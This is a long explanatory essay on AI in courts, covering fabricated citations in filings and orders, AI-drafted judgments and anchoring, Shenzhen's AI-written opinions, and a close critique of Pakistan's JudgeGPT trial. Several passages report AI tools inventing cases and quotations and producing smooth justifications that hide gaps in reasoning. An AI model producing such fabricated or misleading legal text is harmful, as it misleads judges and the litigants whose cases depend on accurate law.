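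A judge may repeat a lawyer's legal errors even after the other side points them out. In *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), a California Court of Appeal case, a mother sought an order protecting her son from his father. The father's lawyer cited an invented case and misstated the statute, treating a fear of imminent serious injury as essential when it is only one of four kinds of abuse. The mother's lawyer pointed out both errors before the ruling. The judge still copied the father's lawyer's passage almost word for word, including a missing space in a citation, and refused the order. The appeal court reversed the decision about 17 months after the tentative ruling and sent the case to a different judge.

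Trial courts do catch some of these errors. The law firm Proskauer's *Quinteros v. Harbor Distrib., LLC* (2026) describes a California trial court that ordered lawyers to pay $6,000 in total over a filing with invented cases, invented quotations and misrepresented authority. But reported cases cannot show what share of errors courts catch, because errors that nobody notices do not appear in them.

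Clerks may be better placed than appeal judges to catch errors, because they can check a draft before anyone signs it. But they may be new to the legal question, unlike the clerk who caught the invented cases in an AI memo. They may also have many citations to check; the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000. The *Campos* opinion still makes checking part of the court's job, whether or not the judge or staff use AI. In *Don't sign blind*, Barmann (2026), a supervising judge in California, likewise argues that judges now share responsibility for verifying the law they rely on.

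### When one side has no lawyer

In *Shahid*, *Campos* and *H. C.*, both sides had lawyers by the time the case reached an appeal court. A cardholder who represents herself may be able to search for a case name, but if she finds nothing, she cannot tell whether the case is invented or just missing from a free database. Liu and colleagues report that commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a single query. Canada, however, has a free public database that covers every court in the country and is nearly complete from 2001 onward.

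Self-represented people also file false citations, because they often don't know that a chatbot can invent cases. Courts may still penalize them financially. In August 2026, a California appeal court ordered a married couple without a lawyer to pay their opponents' legal fees after they relied on invented authorities, according to California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026). Liu and colleagues worry that such penalties will discourage self-represented people from using AI while their opponents keep using it with proper databases.

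A debt buyer's lawyer is more likely to mislead the court with a real case than with an invented one. Suppose the lawyer cites a genuine decision that allowed a declaration like the debt buyer's, but omits a later, contrary decision that the court has to follow. The cardholder could look up the cited case, find that it exists and conclude that the law is against her. If she never answered the summons, no opponent will read the lawyer's proposed order before it goes to the court. A clerk who checks every citation in the order will find nothing wrong, because only new research into whether the hearsay rule bars the declaration would find the omitted decision.

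## Drafting the judgment

A judge who receives a proposed order from a debt buyer's lawyer has a finished text before she has decided anything. Software could put judges in that position in every case. Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, describes AI that reads both sides' papers on a motion and drafts a tentative ruling, a provisional decision for the judge to approve or change. Ehrlich thinks overburdened courts will probably find such AI irresistible.

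A judge can also decide first and then have AI write the reasons. Very few of the US federal judges surveyed in late 2025 used AI to draft orders, so much of the evidence about either approach comes from other countries or from people who are not judges.

### How a draft can settle the result

In the contested case, the judge has to decide whether the cardholder opened the account. Suppose a draft opens with the question of whether the cardholder has rebutted the company's records. That puts the burden of proof on the cardholder, although the company, as the claimant, would normally have to prove its case. The judge can correct this if it is noticed, but every later paragraph of the draft answers the question as framed. Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Invisible judgments*, calls such framing choices "micro-judgments" and warns that badly designed AI can hide them. Dominguez Braswell is a judge,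 and the essay is on the website of Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI.

Drafting also involves selecting facts. If a draft gives two pages to the company's records and one sentence to the former partner's evidence, the records will seem to matter more. A judge who heard the witnesses may object, but a judge deciding the case on paper has nothing to compare the draft with unless she opens the file.

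One of the tests that Rodriguez, the federal judge in Texas, describes in *Judging AI* may show biased framing. The plaintiffs wanted the court to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding standard for a law that restricts a constitutional right, and the defendants wanted a weaker one. The software, which had no legal database to consult, applied strict scrutiny in its draft. Rodriguez had independently done the same, but he suspects that the software did so only because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs. A single draft cannot confirm this, but if he is right, a debt buyer that files 55 pages would have an advantage over a cardholder who files a one-page letter.

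A draft judgment makes one outcome less work for the judge than the other. Suppose she can approve the draft in ten minutes but would need two hours to write reasons for the opposite result. If she is sure the draft is wrong, she will probably write those reasons. If she finds the case close, signing the draft saves her 110 minutes, or almost a full working week over 20 such cases.

Software could remove much of this pressure, since it can write the opposite ruling just as quickly. A court could have it draft both rulings in every case, so that neither result would require more work from the judge than the other. She would still be choosing between two machine-written accounts of the evidence, and both might omit the same document.

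### What the judge loses by not writing

Writing a judgment can expose a weak decision because the judge has to set out each step of her reasoning. Suppose she has decided for the company because someone made a payment on the account. When she starts to write that the payment proves the cardholder knew about the debt, she has to address the cardholder's claim that a former partner made it. She looks for evidence of who paid and finds none, so she needs either another reason for her decision or a different result.

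A language model asked to justify the same decision might write that the payment "is consistent with" the cardholder's knowledge of the account. The payment is equally consistent with the former partner having made it, but the sentence reads smoothly, so the judge may not notice the gap in the reasoning. John Liu, a law professor who studies Chinese courts, says in HKU Bulletin's *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025) that it is "pretty easy to direct the model to write anything you want". He thinks this might reduce judges' self-reflection and reinforce their biases.

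How much this matters depends on how often writing changes a judge's mind. Let *w* be the share of first decisions that are wrong and *d* the share of those that the judge corrects while preparing the reasons. If she never abandons a correct decision,

final error = *w*(1 − *d*)

If 10% of a judge's initial decisions are wrong (*w*) and she corrects 30% of those errors while writing her reasons (*d*), 7% of her final decisions are wrong. If she only reads and edits machine-written reasons, and *d* falls to 10%, then 9% are wrong. For a judge with 700 cases a year, that would mean 14 more wrong decisions. These numbers are illustrative, and *d* surely varies with the type of case. A routine default judgment needs hardly any reasoning, so *d* is probably close to zero and the court loses little by letting software fill in the form. The loss would be greatest in close, contested cases.

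A judge could also run the software on a finished draft to verify or question the text, as Rodriguez suggests. A judge who writes her own reasons and then asks it for the best argument against them keeps the benefit of writing and gets a second check, although she saves no drafting time.

### Experiments with people who are not judges

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 participants each wrote at least five sentences on how social media affects society, in a simulated online discussion. A control group wrote without help. The others used an assistant that suggested continuations of their text, which the researchers had set up to argue for one side. They found that using the assistant affected what participants thought as well as what they wrote.

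Unlike judges, the participants had no case file to check the suggestions against and did not have to give legal reasons that an appeal court might read. On the other hand, many people already have opinions about social media, whereas a judge may have no view of the cardholder's case when she opens the draft. The experiment makes it plausible that a draft could influence her, but does not show how much.

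In that experiment, people received suggestions while they were still writing. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) studied a process closer to a judge deciding first and a machine then writing. The researchers asked 1,501 UK adults for their opinions on three political propositions each. For each proposition, Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT wrote a new paragraph from the participant's rating, bullet points or paragraph. Participants then had to edit the new paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

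The writers edited the paragraphs only 23% of the time, and most of the edits were minor. The median similarity between the edited and original versions was 0.96, where 1 means identical. The researchers also found that AI assistance distorts how others perceive the writers' opinions, so the writers probably approved some text that misrepresented them, even if they left it alone because they were satisfied with it. They knew their own opinions better than anyone else could. A judge who reviews machine-written reasons for her own decision has the same advantage and may also let small distortions pass, though she has more at stake.

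Judges are unlikely to be immune to these effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list research on jurors and professional judges that covers both anchoring and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Anchoring is the greater worry when the judge reads the draft before deciding. Deciding first reduces that risk but may increase the risk of confirmation bias, which becomes the greater worry when the judge then reads a well-written case for her own view. Deciding first also doesn't fully prevent anchoring, since lay people in the guilt experiments who had judged first still became less accurate after seeing a wrong rating.

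### The Shenzhen courts

*How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) studies a court in Shenzhen, China, that systematically uses a language model to write judicial opinions. Liu and Li call it arguably the first court in the world to do so. The judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasoning to support it, and the judge revises that reasoning to produce the final judgment.

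*AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court's statement that each judge in the city handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than in 2024. The court built its AI system in 2024, and dozens more Chinese cities are to adopt it. The figures are the court's own and have no comparison group, so changes in staffing or in the mix of cases could explain part of the increase. They also don't measure how many of the extra decisions were right.

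744 cases over about 250 working days is roughly three a day. A judge with that workload may reach her initial decision quickly, and the model will write equally full reasons whether the decision took her five minutes or five hours. A reader of the judgment, including an appeal judge, could not easily tell how long she had spent on it.

Liu and Li argue that this way of working may amplify errors and biases by reinforcing what the judge already believes. They tested this with real judges, which makes their experiment more relevant than those with lay writers, but the evidence was mixed and does not settle whether deciding first is safe.

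They also expect the order of work to remain stable however good AI becomes, because judges are ultimately accountable for the decision. The Chinese news site Newsgd quotes a speaker who says that "judicial responsibility rests with the human judge". But accountability does not determine the order of work. A judge who signs a lawyer's proposed order is fully responsible for it, even though someone else drafted it. If the Shenzhen model could draft a whole judgment before the judge had opened the file, a judge with three cases a day would have a strong reason to let it. Training may counteract this. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that judges who received training became more likely to decide for themselves and use AI only to write up their reasons.

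### American judges who decide first

When Rodriguez published his tests in 2025, he did not use generative AI to draft any order that he filed, and he warned that judges could become anchored to its answers. Wu reports in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, a 2026 Washington Post article, that Rodriguez now sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided on the judgment, in areas of law that he knows particularly well. Knowing the area may matter as much as deciding first, because a judge who knows it can notice when a draft omits an important case.

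Samantha Jessner, a judge in Los Angeles who is testing the Learned Hand software, and Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, also told Wu that they decide before the machine writes a draft. All three were describing their own habits, and judges may not always know when they made up their minds.

AI has often worked on the file before the judge decides the case. Rodriguez uses it before hearings to build a timeline, suggest questions for the lawyers and identify weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument. In a hypothetical age discrimination case, he would upload all the evidence and ask for statements that appear discriminatory. If the software misses one, he may decide the case without it, and the draft will omit it too. So a judge who decides before seeing a draft can still depend on the software's selection of facts.

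Editing can also make a weak decision look stronger. Patterson says that with a draft "you can plus it up with relevant facts and additional case law". Someone adding support to a settled conclusion will naturally look for material that fits it. It might be better to use some of the time saved on drafting to look for facts that don't fit the conclusion.

### Two withdrawn orders

In July 2025, two US district judges withdrew error-filled orders that their staff had prepared using AI. In one of the orders, Julien Neals of New Jersey had refused to dismiss a lawsuit in which investors accused the drug company CorMedix of misleading them. Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, set out the errors in a letter to Neals. The opinion quoted a defendant as saying that the company had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing", but the cited source contained no such statement.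 This error mattered because the investors had to prove that the defendants' statements were misleading. The opinion also reported that other courts had refused to dismiss cases that they had in fact dismissed.

Neals (2025) replied that a law-school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, and that an early draft had gone onto the docket, the court's public record, before the usual review. He did not explain how legal research led to invented quotations attributed to the company. He had banned the use of generative AI for research or drafting verbally, and has now put the ban in writing.

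The other order, by Henry Wingate in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties, misquoted the state law and referred to four people who do not appear in the case. Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity as a drafting assistant to synthesise public information from the docket. Here too, someone had docketed an early draft by mistake. Wingate maintains that the errors did not affect the core legal reasoning or the result.

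Neither judge says whether he had chosen the result before his staff member turned to AI, so the two orders do not clearly show whether the decision or the draft came first. They are better evidence that AI-generated text may become a binding order with little review. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit to Using AI After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025) notes that the letters raise questions about how closely the judges scrutinise documents issued under their names.

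Neals later issued a corrected opinion and again refused to dismiss the case, as Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports. The unchanged result could mean that the invented quotations had never mattered to it, or that the first opinion had committed him to an answer, which he then found other reasons to support.

Wingate now has a second law clerk independently review every draft before he receives it, and his staff attach printed copies of all cited cases to the final draft. The printouts should expose invented cases and quotations, and a clerk who reads the record could notice if the draft names people who are not in it. Neither measure would reliably reveal a contrary case that the draft omits. In both lawsuits, lawyers for the losing side pointed out the errors, after 22 days in New Jersey and within three days in Mississippi.

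### Are machine drafts different from law clerks' drafts?

Judges have long signed drafts written by law clerks, so it may seem inconsistent to object to a machine's. Human drafts can mislead a judge too, as when the judge in *H. C. v. Contreras* copied a lawyer's legal error. Rodriguez likewise writes that uncritical copying is not exclusive to AI. These examples do not show how often a clerk's draft changes the result, which is hard to measure because nobody sees what the judge would have decided without it. But if a machine's draft can anchor a judge, a clerk's presumably can too, so it is sensible for her to decide before reading either one.

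The Administrative Office of the US Courts (2025) describes interim guidance that holds federal judges and staff accountable for all work they do with AI and recommends that they independently verify all AI output. The guidance also cautions against delegating core judicial functions to AI, including deciding cases.

Before signing a clerk's draft, the judge can ask why it says so little about the former partner, and the clerk may remember a good reason or admit to having overlooked him. Software will also give an explanation if she asks, but it may be a new justification that has little to do with why he got so little attention. A clerk who can't find reasons that support the decision can also tell the judge. A judge who delegates to a clerk therefore keeps some of the benefit of writing, provided the clerk actually writes the draft.

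Wingate's clerk used AI as a drafting assistant in preparing the withdrawn orders, and Neals's intern used it without telling anyone. A judge who trusts a draft, assuming that a careful clerk has read the file, may be relying on AI output that the clerk hardly checked.

Machines also differ from clerks in how their errors are distributed. Suppose 100 judges each rely on a draft about the same hearsay question, and each draft has a 5% chance of getting the law wrong. On average, five drafts will be wrong, whoever writes them. But the number can vary much more if the errors tend to occur together. With *n* drafts, an error rate of *p* and a correlation of *ρ* between the errors in any two drafts,

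standard deviation = √(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*))

The standard deviation measures how far the number of wrong drafts typically differs from the expected five. It is 2.2 if the errors are independent, 9.9 if their correlation is 0.2, and 21.8 if the drafts are all right or all wrong together. In that last case, there is a 95% chance that no draft is wrong and a 5% chance that all 100 are.

Clerks' errors are also partly correlated, because clerks learn from the same textbooks and read the same leading cases. The correlation would probably be higher if many courts shared the same software. A vendor that found a mistake could correct it everywhere at once, but finding it could take longer. When clerks read the hearsay rule differently, judges issue conflicting rulings, which give lawyers a reason to appeal and an appeal court a reason to settle the question. If 100 judges all sign drafts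 with the same mistake, there are no conflicting rulings to draw attention to it.

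## The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan's courts

Mehmood and colleagues built an AI assistant called JudgeGPT for Pakistan's trial courts and tested it with 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges, in 118 district courts. They describe the test as the first large-scale field experiment with generative AI in a national justice system. They report that courts with more trained users resolved more cases and that appeals did not rise.

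Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 30 in England and Wales, and a judge in the JudgeGPT trial decides about 115 cases a month. The researchers tested their own tool, and one of them, Elliott Ash, taught the accompanying courses, though they declare no competing financial interests.

### The tool and the three arms

JudgeGPT is a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It searches 128,292 court decisions and 943 statutes by keyword, sends the ten best passages to the model, and provides footnotes that link to the sources. Hidden instructions tell the model to cite only the cases it receives.

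| Arm | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | When the course began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work | March 2024 (487 judges), September 2024 (492), February 2025 (218) |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law | February 2025 |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law | February 2025 |

The targeted course was six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom, with homework. It covered prompting, summarising and drafting, with repeated reminders to check the sources. The generic course covered legal search tools and AI bias but did not teach JudgeGPT. The control group took the generic course without access to JudgeGPT, so the difference between it and the group that had both should reflect access to the tool alone.

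Targeted training led judges to use JudgeGPT much more than generic training did. After 40 weeks, judges with targeted training had logged in nearly 60 times on average and sent more than 200 prompts, while those with generic training had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50.

In the follow-up survey, however, 55% of control judges said they used generative AI at least once or twice a week, so the trial compares JudgeGPT with whatever chatbots judges had found for themselves. Targeted training raised the share of judges using AI that often by about 13 percentage points.

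Use of JudgeGPT also fell, from a peak of 692 active users in March 2025 to 234 by May 2026, or 15% of registered accounts. Some judges may have moved to newer chatbots, since GPT-4 was old by then.

### More than one lottery

The three arms did not come from a single random draw. In February 2024, the researchers randomly chose about half of the first 980 applicants to get JudgeGPT at once and left the other 492 waiting as a control group. Word of the password-protected tool spread, and another 205 judges asked for it. According to an update on the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record the designs of their trials, the researchers decided against simply adding these judges to the control group because they had not been in the first draw.

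On 26 April 2024, the researchers pooled the 492 waiting judges with the 205 newcomers and randomly assigned them again to two groups. According to Mehmood and colleagues, 349 of the 697 would take the course in September, and the other 348 would wait until November and serve as controls. This was sensible because judges who apply after hearing about a tool may be keener than the rest, and a new draw spreads them roughly evenly over both groups.

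But the April draw does not seem to have decided who got the tool. In their October 2024 plan, Mehmood and colleagues put all 492 of the original waiting judges in the September course. They held a new draw on 23 October for 580 later applicants, which produced the groups of 218, 180 and 182. JudgeGPT's registered accounts grew by 490 in September 2024, which fits 492 new users much better than 349. Neither the plan nor the final paper explains what happened to the April draw.

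As a result, all the judges who applied first were in the targeted arm, and both comparison arms contain only later applicants. Only 218 of the 1,197 judges with targeted training were in the same draw as the judges they are compared with. The later applicants rated their legal research ability lower (about 6.2 out of 10, compared with 6.7) and used online legal resources less. These differences are small, but they existed before the trial and were not due to chance.

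When the researchers compared only those 218 judges with the other two arms, the estimated increase in frequent AI use shrank to about 8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Support for using AI in judicial work still rose slightly. These estimates are less precise because the sample is smaller, but random assignment fully supports only these.

Many judges also did not answer the follow-up survey, so the analysis covers 1,070 of the 1,559. The numbers in each arm imply response rates of 73% with targeted training, 53% with generic training and 58% in the control group. The researchers calculated how far these differences could distort the results under standard assumptions, and the effects of targeted training stayed above zero.

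### From judges to districts

Pakistan publishes the number of resolved cases by district rather than by judge, so the researchers could not directly compare the output of judges in different arms. They calculated each district's exposure to the tool instead:

exposure = judges who got JudgeGPT in March 2024 / judges working in the district in 2023

They then asked whether districts with higher exposure resolved more cases in 2024 than their own record would suggest. With *β* for the effect of exposure, the model is

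cases = district effect + year effect + *β* × exposure (in 2024 only) + controls

The district effect removes lasting differences between busy and quiet districts, and the year effect removes changes that were the same everywhere. The estimate of *β* is 9,239, the number of extra cases a year if every judge in a district had the tool and training rather than none. In the median district, about 20% of judges did:

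0.20 × 9,239 ≈ 1,848 extra cases a year

The average district resolves 29,201 cases a year, so 1,848 extra cases is an increase of 6.3%. But a few very large districts raise that average. The median annual district total is 11,731, and for a district of that size the increase would be 16%.

The effect per user is much larger than 6.3%, because only a fifth of the judges had the tool. In an average district of 20 judges, four users would have to produce all the extra cases. Each would have to add 462 cases a year, or 38.5 a month on top of the usual 115, an increase of a third.

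### Is the increase believable?

During the first six months, when only the March group and a few test users had accounts, JudgeGPT recorded about ten conversations per account per month. An effect of 38.5 cases a month would mean nearly four extra cases per conversation. One good template might help with many similar cases, and users might have passed drafts to colleagues, whose extra cases would count in the district total. Mehmood and colleagues found almost no such spillovers, but they tested for them only in survey answers about attitudes and AI use. It seems more likely that something else caused part of the increase.

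The number of applicants in each district is one possible confounder. Suppose two districts have 20 judges each. In the first, ten apply and the draw gives five of them the tool, while in the second, two apply and one gets it. Exposure is 25% in the first district and 5% in the second, mostly because more judges applied in the first. Courts where many judges volunteer for evening classes might have become faster even without the tool. The model controls for the numbers of judges and vacancies but not for the number of applicants. Comparing districts with similar numbers of applicants would make better use of the random draw.

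Pakistan's courts closed 5.0 million cases in 2024, up from 3.3 million the year before. Closures rose by 82% for criminal cases but only 15% for civil cases. Even if the estimate is right, the 487 users account for about 225,000 of the 1.65 million extra cases. Whatever caused the rest of the increase could have been strongest in the districts where more judges had the tool. The year effect would not remove this, because it subtracts the same number of cases from every district.

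An alternative calculation in the appendix, which uses the logarithm of the number of users instead of their share, adds to this doubt. Its estimate implies that going from four users to eight would add about 15,000 decided cases a year. Each new user would have to decide more than 3,700 extra cases a year, when a judge normally decides about 1,400 in total. The estimate probably reflects growth in large districts.

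The summary statistics also list an impossible average of 1.68 and maximum of 48 for exposure, which should be a share between 0 and 1. The 487 users were about 20% of the judges in these districts, so the average should be near 0.2. The error may be only in the table, but if the same numbers went into the main analysis, a handful of districts could have produced most of the result.

More trained users may well have led to more resolved cases. Districts with higher exposure did not differ significantly from the others before the trial, the estimates for earlier years are small, and the increase remains when the researchers leave out any one region. But 1,848 is an unreliable estimate of its size.

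These case numbers also cannot show whether the training mattered, because they end in December 2024, two months before the generic and control arms began their courses. The Decoder reports that most of the gains disappear without training, but the trial supports this only for how much judges used the tool. Nobody has compared how many cases were resolved by judges who had targeted training and judges who had generic training.

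### The savings figure

The Decoder's headline gives a return of $38.50 per dollar invested. Mehmood and colleagues derive the figure from the estimate of 38.5 extra cases per judge per month, and the two numbers match only by coincidence. Ten judges without the tool resolve 1,150 cases a month. At 153.5 cases each, it would take 7.5 judges with the tool to do the same, which the researchers round up to eight. Two salaries of $12,323 come to $24,646 a year, and JudgeGPT for eight judges costs $624:

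(24,646 − 624) / 624 ≈ 38.5

Pakistan did not cut any judges' posts, so nobody has saved this money. The researchers call the result a benchmark for the value of the extra capacity. The cost covers computing but not the labour of building the tool, maintaining it or helping users. At $20 per user per month, about three times the recorded cost, the return falls to $11.8. Both returns depend on the doubtful increase of a third per judge. The tool was cheap to run, at about $64,000 for 27 months.

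### Faster decisions and appeals

Judges with JudgeGPT reported no meaningful change in their workload or in the hours they spent on legal research or administration. If they did decide a third more cases in the same time, they spent less time on each. At about 16 hours of research and writing a week, the time per case would drop from 37 minutes to 27. The tool may have done the work of those ten minutes equally well, or the judges may have examined the cases less closely.

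Mehmood and colleagues first check this with appeals, which averaged 19.4 per 1,000 resolved cases. They estimate that appeals fell by about 0.17 per 1,000 at median exposure, a change that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). They therefore found no sign that losing parties challenged the extra decisions more often.

These are appeals to another judge within the district courts. An average district has 460 civil appeals a year and only ten criminal ones, although it resolves more criminal cases than civil. There are 38 appeals per 1,000 civil cases but only 0.6 per 1,000 criminal cases, presumably because most criminal appeals go to a higher court. The measure would therefore miss nearly any decline in the quality of criminal decisions.

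A change in the mix of cases can also lower the appeal rate without any change in quality. If all 1,848 extra cases in an average district were criminal, total appeals per 1,000 cases would fall from 16.1 to 15.2, a much larger drop than in the trial. The alternative calculation suggests a larger effect on criminal cases than on civil ones, but its results are hard to trust.

The researchers do not have data on reversals yet, because appeals in Pakistan often take years.

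### Length, citations and readability

The researchers also collected about 4,000 judgments from before and after the trial. Their analysis of writing quality covers 259 judges, or 17% of the sample. The judgments may not be typical, because judges submitted them for a course, and the targeted course included homework that required AI.

The table gives the estimated effect of using JudgeGPT after targeted training. The 95% intervals follow from the published standard errors.

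| Measure | Control average | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that a detector classed as AI-written | 15% | +8.5 points | +0.3 to +16.7 |
| Length in words | About 1,850 | −104 | −537 to +328 |
| References to statutes and precedents | 7.4 | −2.9 | −8.9 to +3.1 |
| Readability (standardised) | 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.08 to +0.08 |
| Later judgment preferred to earlier one | 42% | +16.9 points | −0.3 to +34.1 |

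Mehmood and colleagues find little evidence that the judgments got worse, but the intervals for length and references are wide enough to include a substantial decline. The estimates for references are negative in both JudgeGPT arms, and a test better suited to this small sample gives a joint p-value of 0.037. Fewer references could mean that judges had cut unnecessary citations, or that they had stopped citing cases the parties needed to see.

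Readability and correctness are almost unrelated. The researchers use the Gunning Fog index, which depends only on the length of sentences and the share of long words:

index = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

A judgment against the wrong person can be as readable and as long as one against the right person. For example, "The claim succeeds" and "The claim fails" get the same score. The count of references has a similar weakness, because an invented case would count as much as a real one.

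A language model also scored judgments for bias against women and for relying on Islamic authority more than the case required. Neither score changed significantly. The scores measure bias in the wording of judgments, so they would not detect a judge who decided for one group more often but wrote in neutral language.

### Which judgment is better?

The most informative measure of the judgments' text compared pairs of judgments by the same judge, one from before the trial and one from after it. GPT-5-mini, a newer OpenAI model, compared their clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning, with no indication of which came first. It rated the later judgment better in 42% of comparisons in the control group and about 59% in the group given JudgeGPT and targeted training.

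That would be a large improvement, but the evidence for it is weak. The interval in the table just includes zero, and the test suited to the small sample gives p = 0.19 for the two JudgeGPT arms together. The estimate for generic training is even higher, at about 40 points, but it is too imprecise to show much. So there is no evidence that the targeted course, rather than access to the tool, improved the writing. The results also do not support the warning in an appendix that access without targeted training may reduce the quality of judgments.

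To check GPT-5-mini, two Pakistani lawyers rated the same 90 pairs without knowing who had written them or when. The table leaves out ties.

| Comparison | Same judgment preferred |
|---|---|
| One lawyer and the other | 73.0% |
| The lawyers and GPT-5-mini | 70.6% |
| GPT-5-mini and both lawyers, when the lawyers agreed | 75.9% |

Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.46 between the two lawyers and 0.41 between the lawyers and GPT-5-mini. The model is therefore about as good a rater as a second lawyer, but experienced lawyers often disagree about which judgment is better. The paper does not report whether the lawyers themselves preferred the judgments that judges wrote after getting JudgeGPT.

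Neither the lawyers nor the model had the case files, so all three raters could prefer a clear judgment that gets the facts wrong to a clumsy but correct one. For example, the clear judgment might say that a defendant made a payment when a bank record in the file shows that someone else did. The two judgments in a pair also concern different cases, so one may look better because its case was simpler.

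### What judges asked for

Another model sorted the conversations of 805 judges by task. The Decoder puts the number of judges at about 1,500, but the paper's table covers 805. These are average shares of a judge's conversations:

| Task | Share |
|---|---|
| General legal questions | 39.7% |
| Improving text the judge had written | 16.7% |
| Writing new text | 15.2% |
| Finding statutes and earlier cases | 11.8% |
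| Choosing the outcome of a specific case | 7.8% |
| Summarising a document or answering questions about it | 4.2% |
| Everything else | 4.6% |

Legal research (the first and fourth rows) makes up about half of the total, and drafting and editing make up about a third. Judges seldom asked for summaries, although summarising was one of the uses the targeted course recommended.

The researchers also classified conversations by how much of the thinking judges left to JudgeGPT. In 55% of conversations, the judge wanted information about the law. In 17%, the judge had already settled the substance and wanted help writing, editing or formatting it. In 18%, the judge delegated a substantive task by asking the tool to choose the result, supply the reasoning or write an order with little guidance. One judge, for example, described a dispute between two brothers over a family business and asked, "what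 should be the fate of case?"

If that 18% holds for all 135,021 recorded conversations, JudgeGPT received about 24,000 such requests in 27 months. The classification used only the judges' prompts, so it does not show what the tool answered or whether the judge followed it. A judge might have asked out of curiosity after making up her mind, and the answer to a general question about bail could have settled a real case without the question being counted as delegation.

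Targeted training shifted judges' use of the tool towards improving text and summarising, and away from general legal questions, which they had been taught were especially prone to hallucination. Trained judges also more often made the decision first and used the tool only to write it up, though a prompt that states a result does not show how carefully the judge reached it.

Targeted training can reduce the share of a judge's questions that are risky but increase their number if the judge also uses the tool more. Suppose general legal questions make up 45% of one judge's 50 prompts after generic training and 35% of another judge's 200 prompts after targeted training. The first judge asks about 22 of these risky questions and the second asks 70. Targeted training may therefore make each use of the tool safer but lead to more errors in total, unless judges also check the answers more carefully.

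### Hallucinations and the choice of stage

The researchers report no hallucination rate for JudgeGPT. The trial's entry on the AEA RCT Registry describes the system, "especially with the associated training", as protected against hallucination and false citations. The footnotes and the instruction to cite only retrieved cases should help, but the model can still cite a real case for a point it does not support. The trial did not measure over-reliance on the system.

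Judges chose whether to use JudgeGPT for research, drafting or the decision, so if they did resolve more cases, the trial cannot show which use was responsible. Targeted training changed the mix of tasks but also quadrupled the number of prompts, so the effects of these two changes are hard to separate. Another trial could test these uses separately by giving some judges a version that only finds sources and others a version that only edits their text.

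The researchers did not check how many of the cases cited in the judgments exist, but they could do so without another trial. They already have about 4,000 judgments and a database of Pakistani case law in which to look up the citations.

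## Recommending a decision to the judge

Judges in Pakistan seldom asked JudgeGPT which result to choose, but in many American criminal courts a judge receives a recommendation without asking for one. Suppose the police arrest a 22-year-old man for smashing a shop window. At a short first hearing, a judge decides whether he can go home until his trial or has to pay bail first. She has a printed sheet with scores for the risk that he will miss court or be arrested again, and a recommendation based on them.

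Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions about such tools: whether they predict what they are supposed to predict, whether they do so better than judges, and whether judges decide better with them. A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the others. For example, an accurate tool has no effect if judges ignore it, and a tool that predicts better than the average judge can still mislead a good judge.

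### From a criminal record to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is the most rigorously tested of these tools. According to the Access to Justice Lab's *Dane County PSA DMF RCT Interim Report*, scientists funded by the foundation Arnold Ventures built it by reviewing past data on criminal history, new crimes and missed court dates. It uses nine factors, none of which is race or gender: the defendant's age, the pending charge and seven measures of the defendant's record, such as earlier convictions.

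Each factor has a whole-number weight. The weights seem to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, and to have been rounded to make scoring easy. The weighted factors produce one score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another for a new arrest, and a flag for a high risk of violent crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that most risk tools in use rely on such older methods rather than machine learning, although people often call the tools AI.

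A separate set of rules, the Decision-Making Framework, then turns the scores into a recommendation. Its main part is a grid with one score along each side and release conditions in each cell. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) explains that local officials, such as judges, prosecutors and public defenders, decide together what each cell recommends. The man with the broken window would therefore get the same scores everywhere but might get different recommendations in different counties. The type of charge can also override the grid. In New Jersey, a murder charge leads to a recommendation of "no release" whatever the scores.

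### How well the scores predict

The usual measure of these tools, as in the lie-detection research, is the AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, found values from 0.64 to 0.73. Another review, of sentencing tools, found values from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people, and from 0.42 to 0.82 in all studies.

An AUC of 0.70 means that in 70% of random pairs of one person who goes on to offend and one who does not, the person who offends has the higher score. This ranking is useful, but the AUC doesn't show whether the predicted risks are accurate. If a tool gives a group of defendants a 10% risk, about 10% of them should go on to offend, and very few studies check this. Most studies also measure offending by arrests or convictions, which may partly reflect where the police patrol.

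The AUC also leaves open how high a score should be before the tool recommends bail. Take 1,000 arrestees, 280 of whom would be arrested again if released, and a tool with an AUC of 0.70. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the choice looks like this:

| Tool recommends bail for | Correctly | Unnecessarily | Future arrests it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 people | 80 | 70 | 200 |
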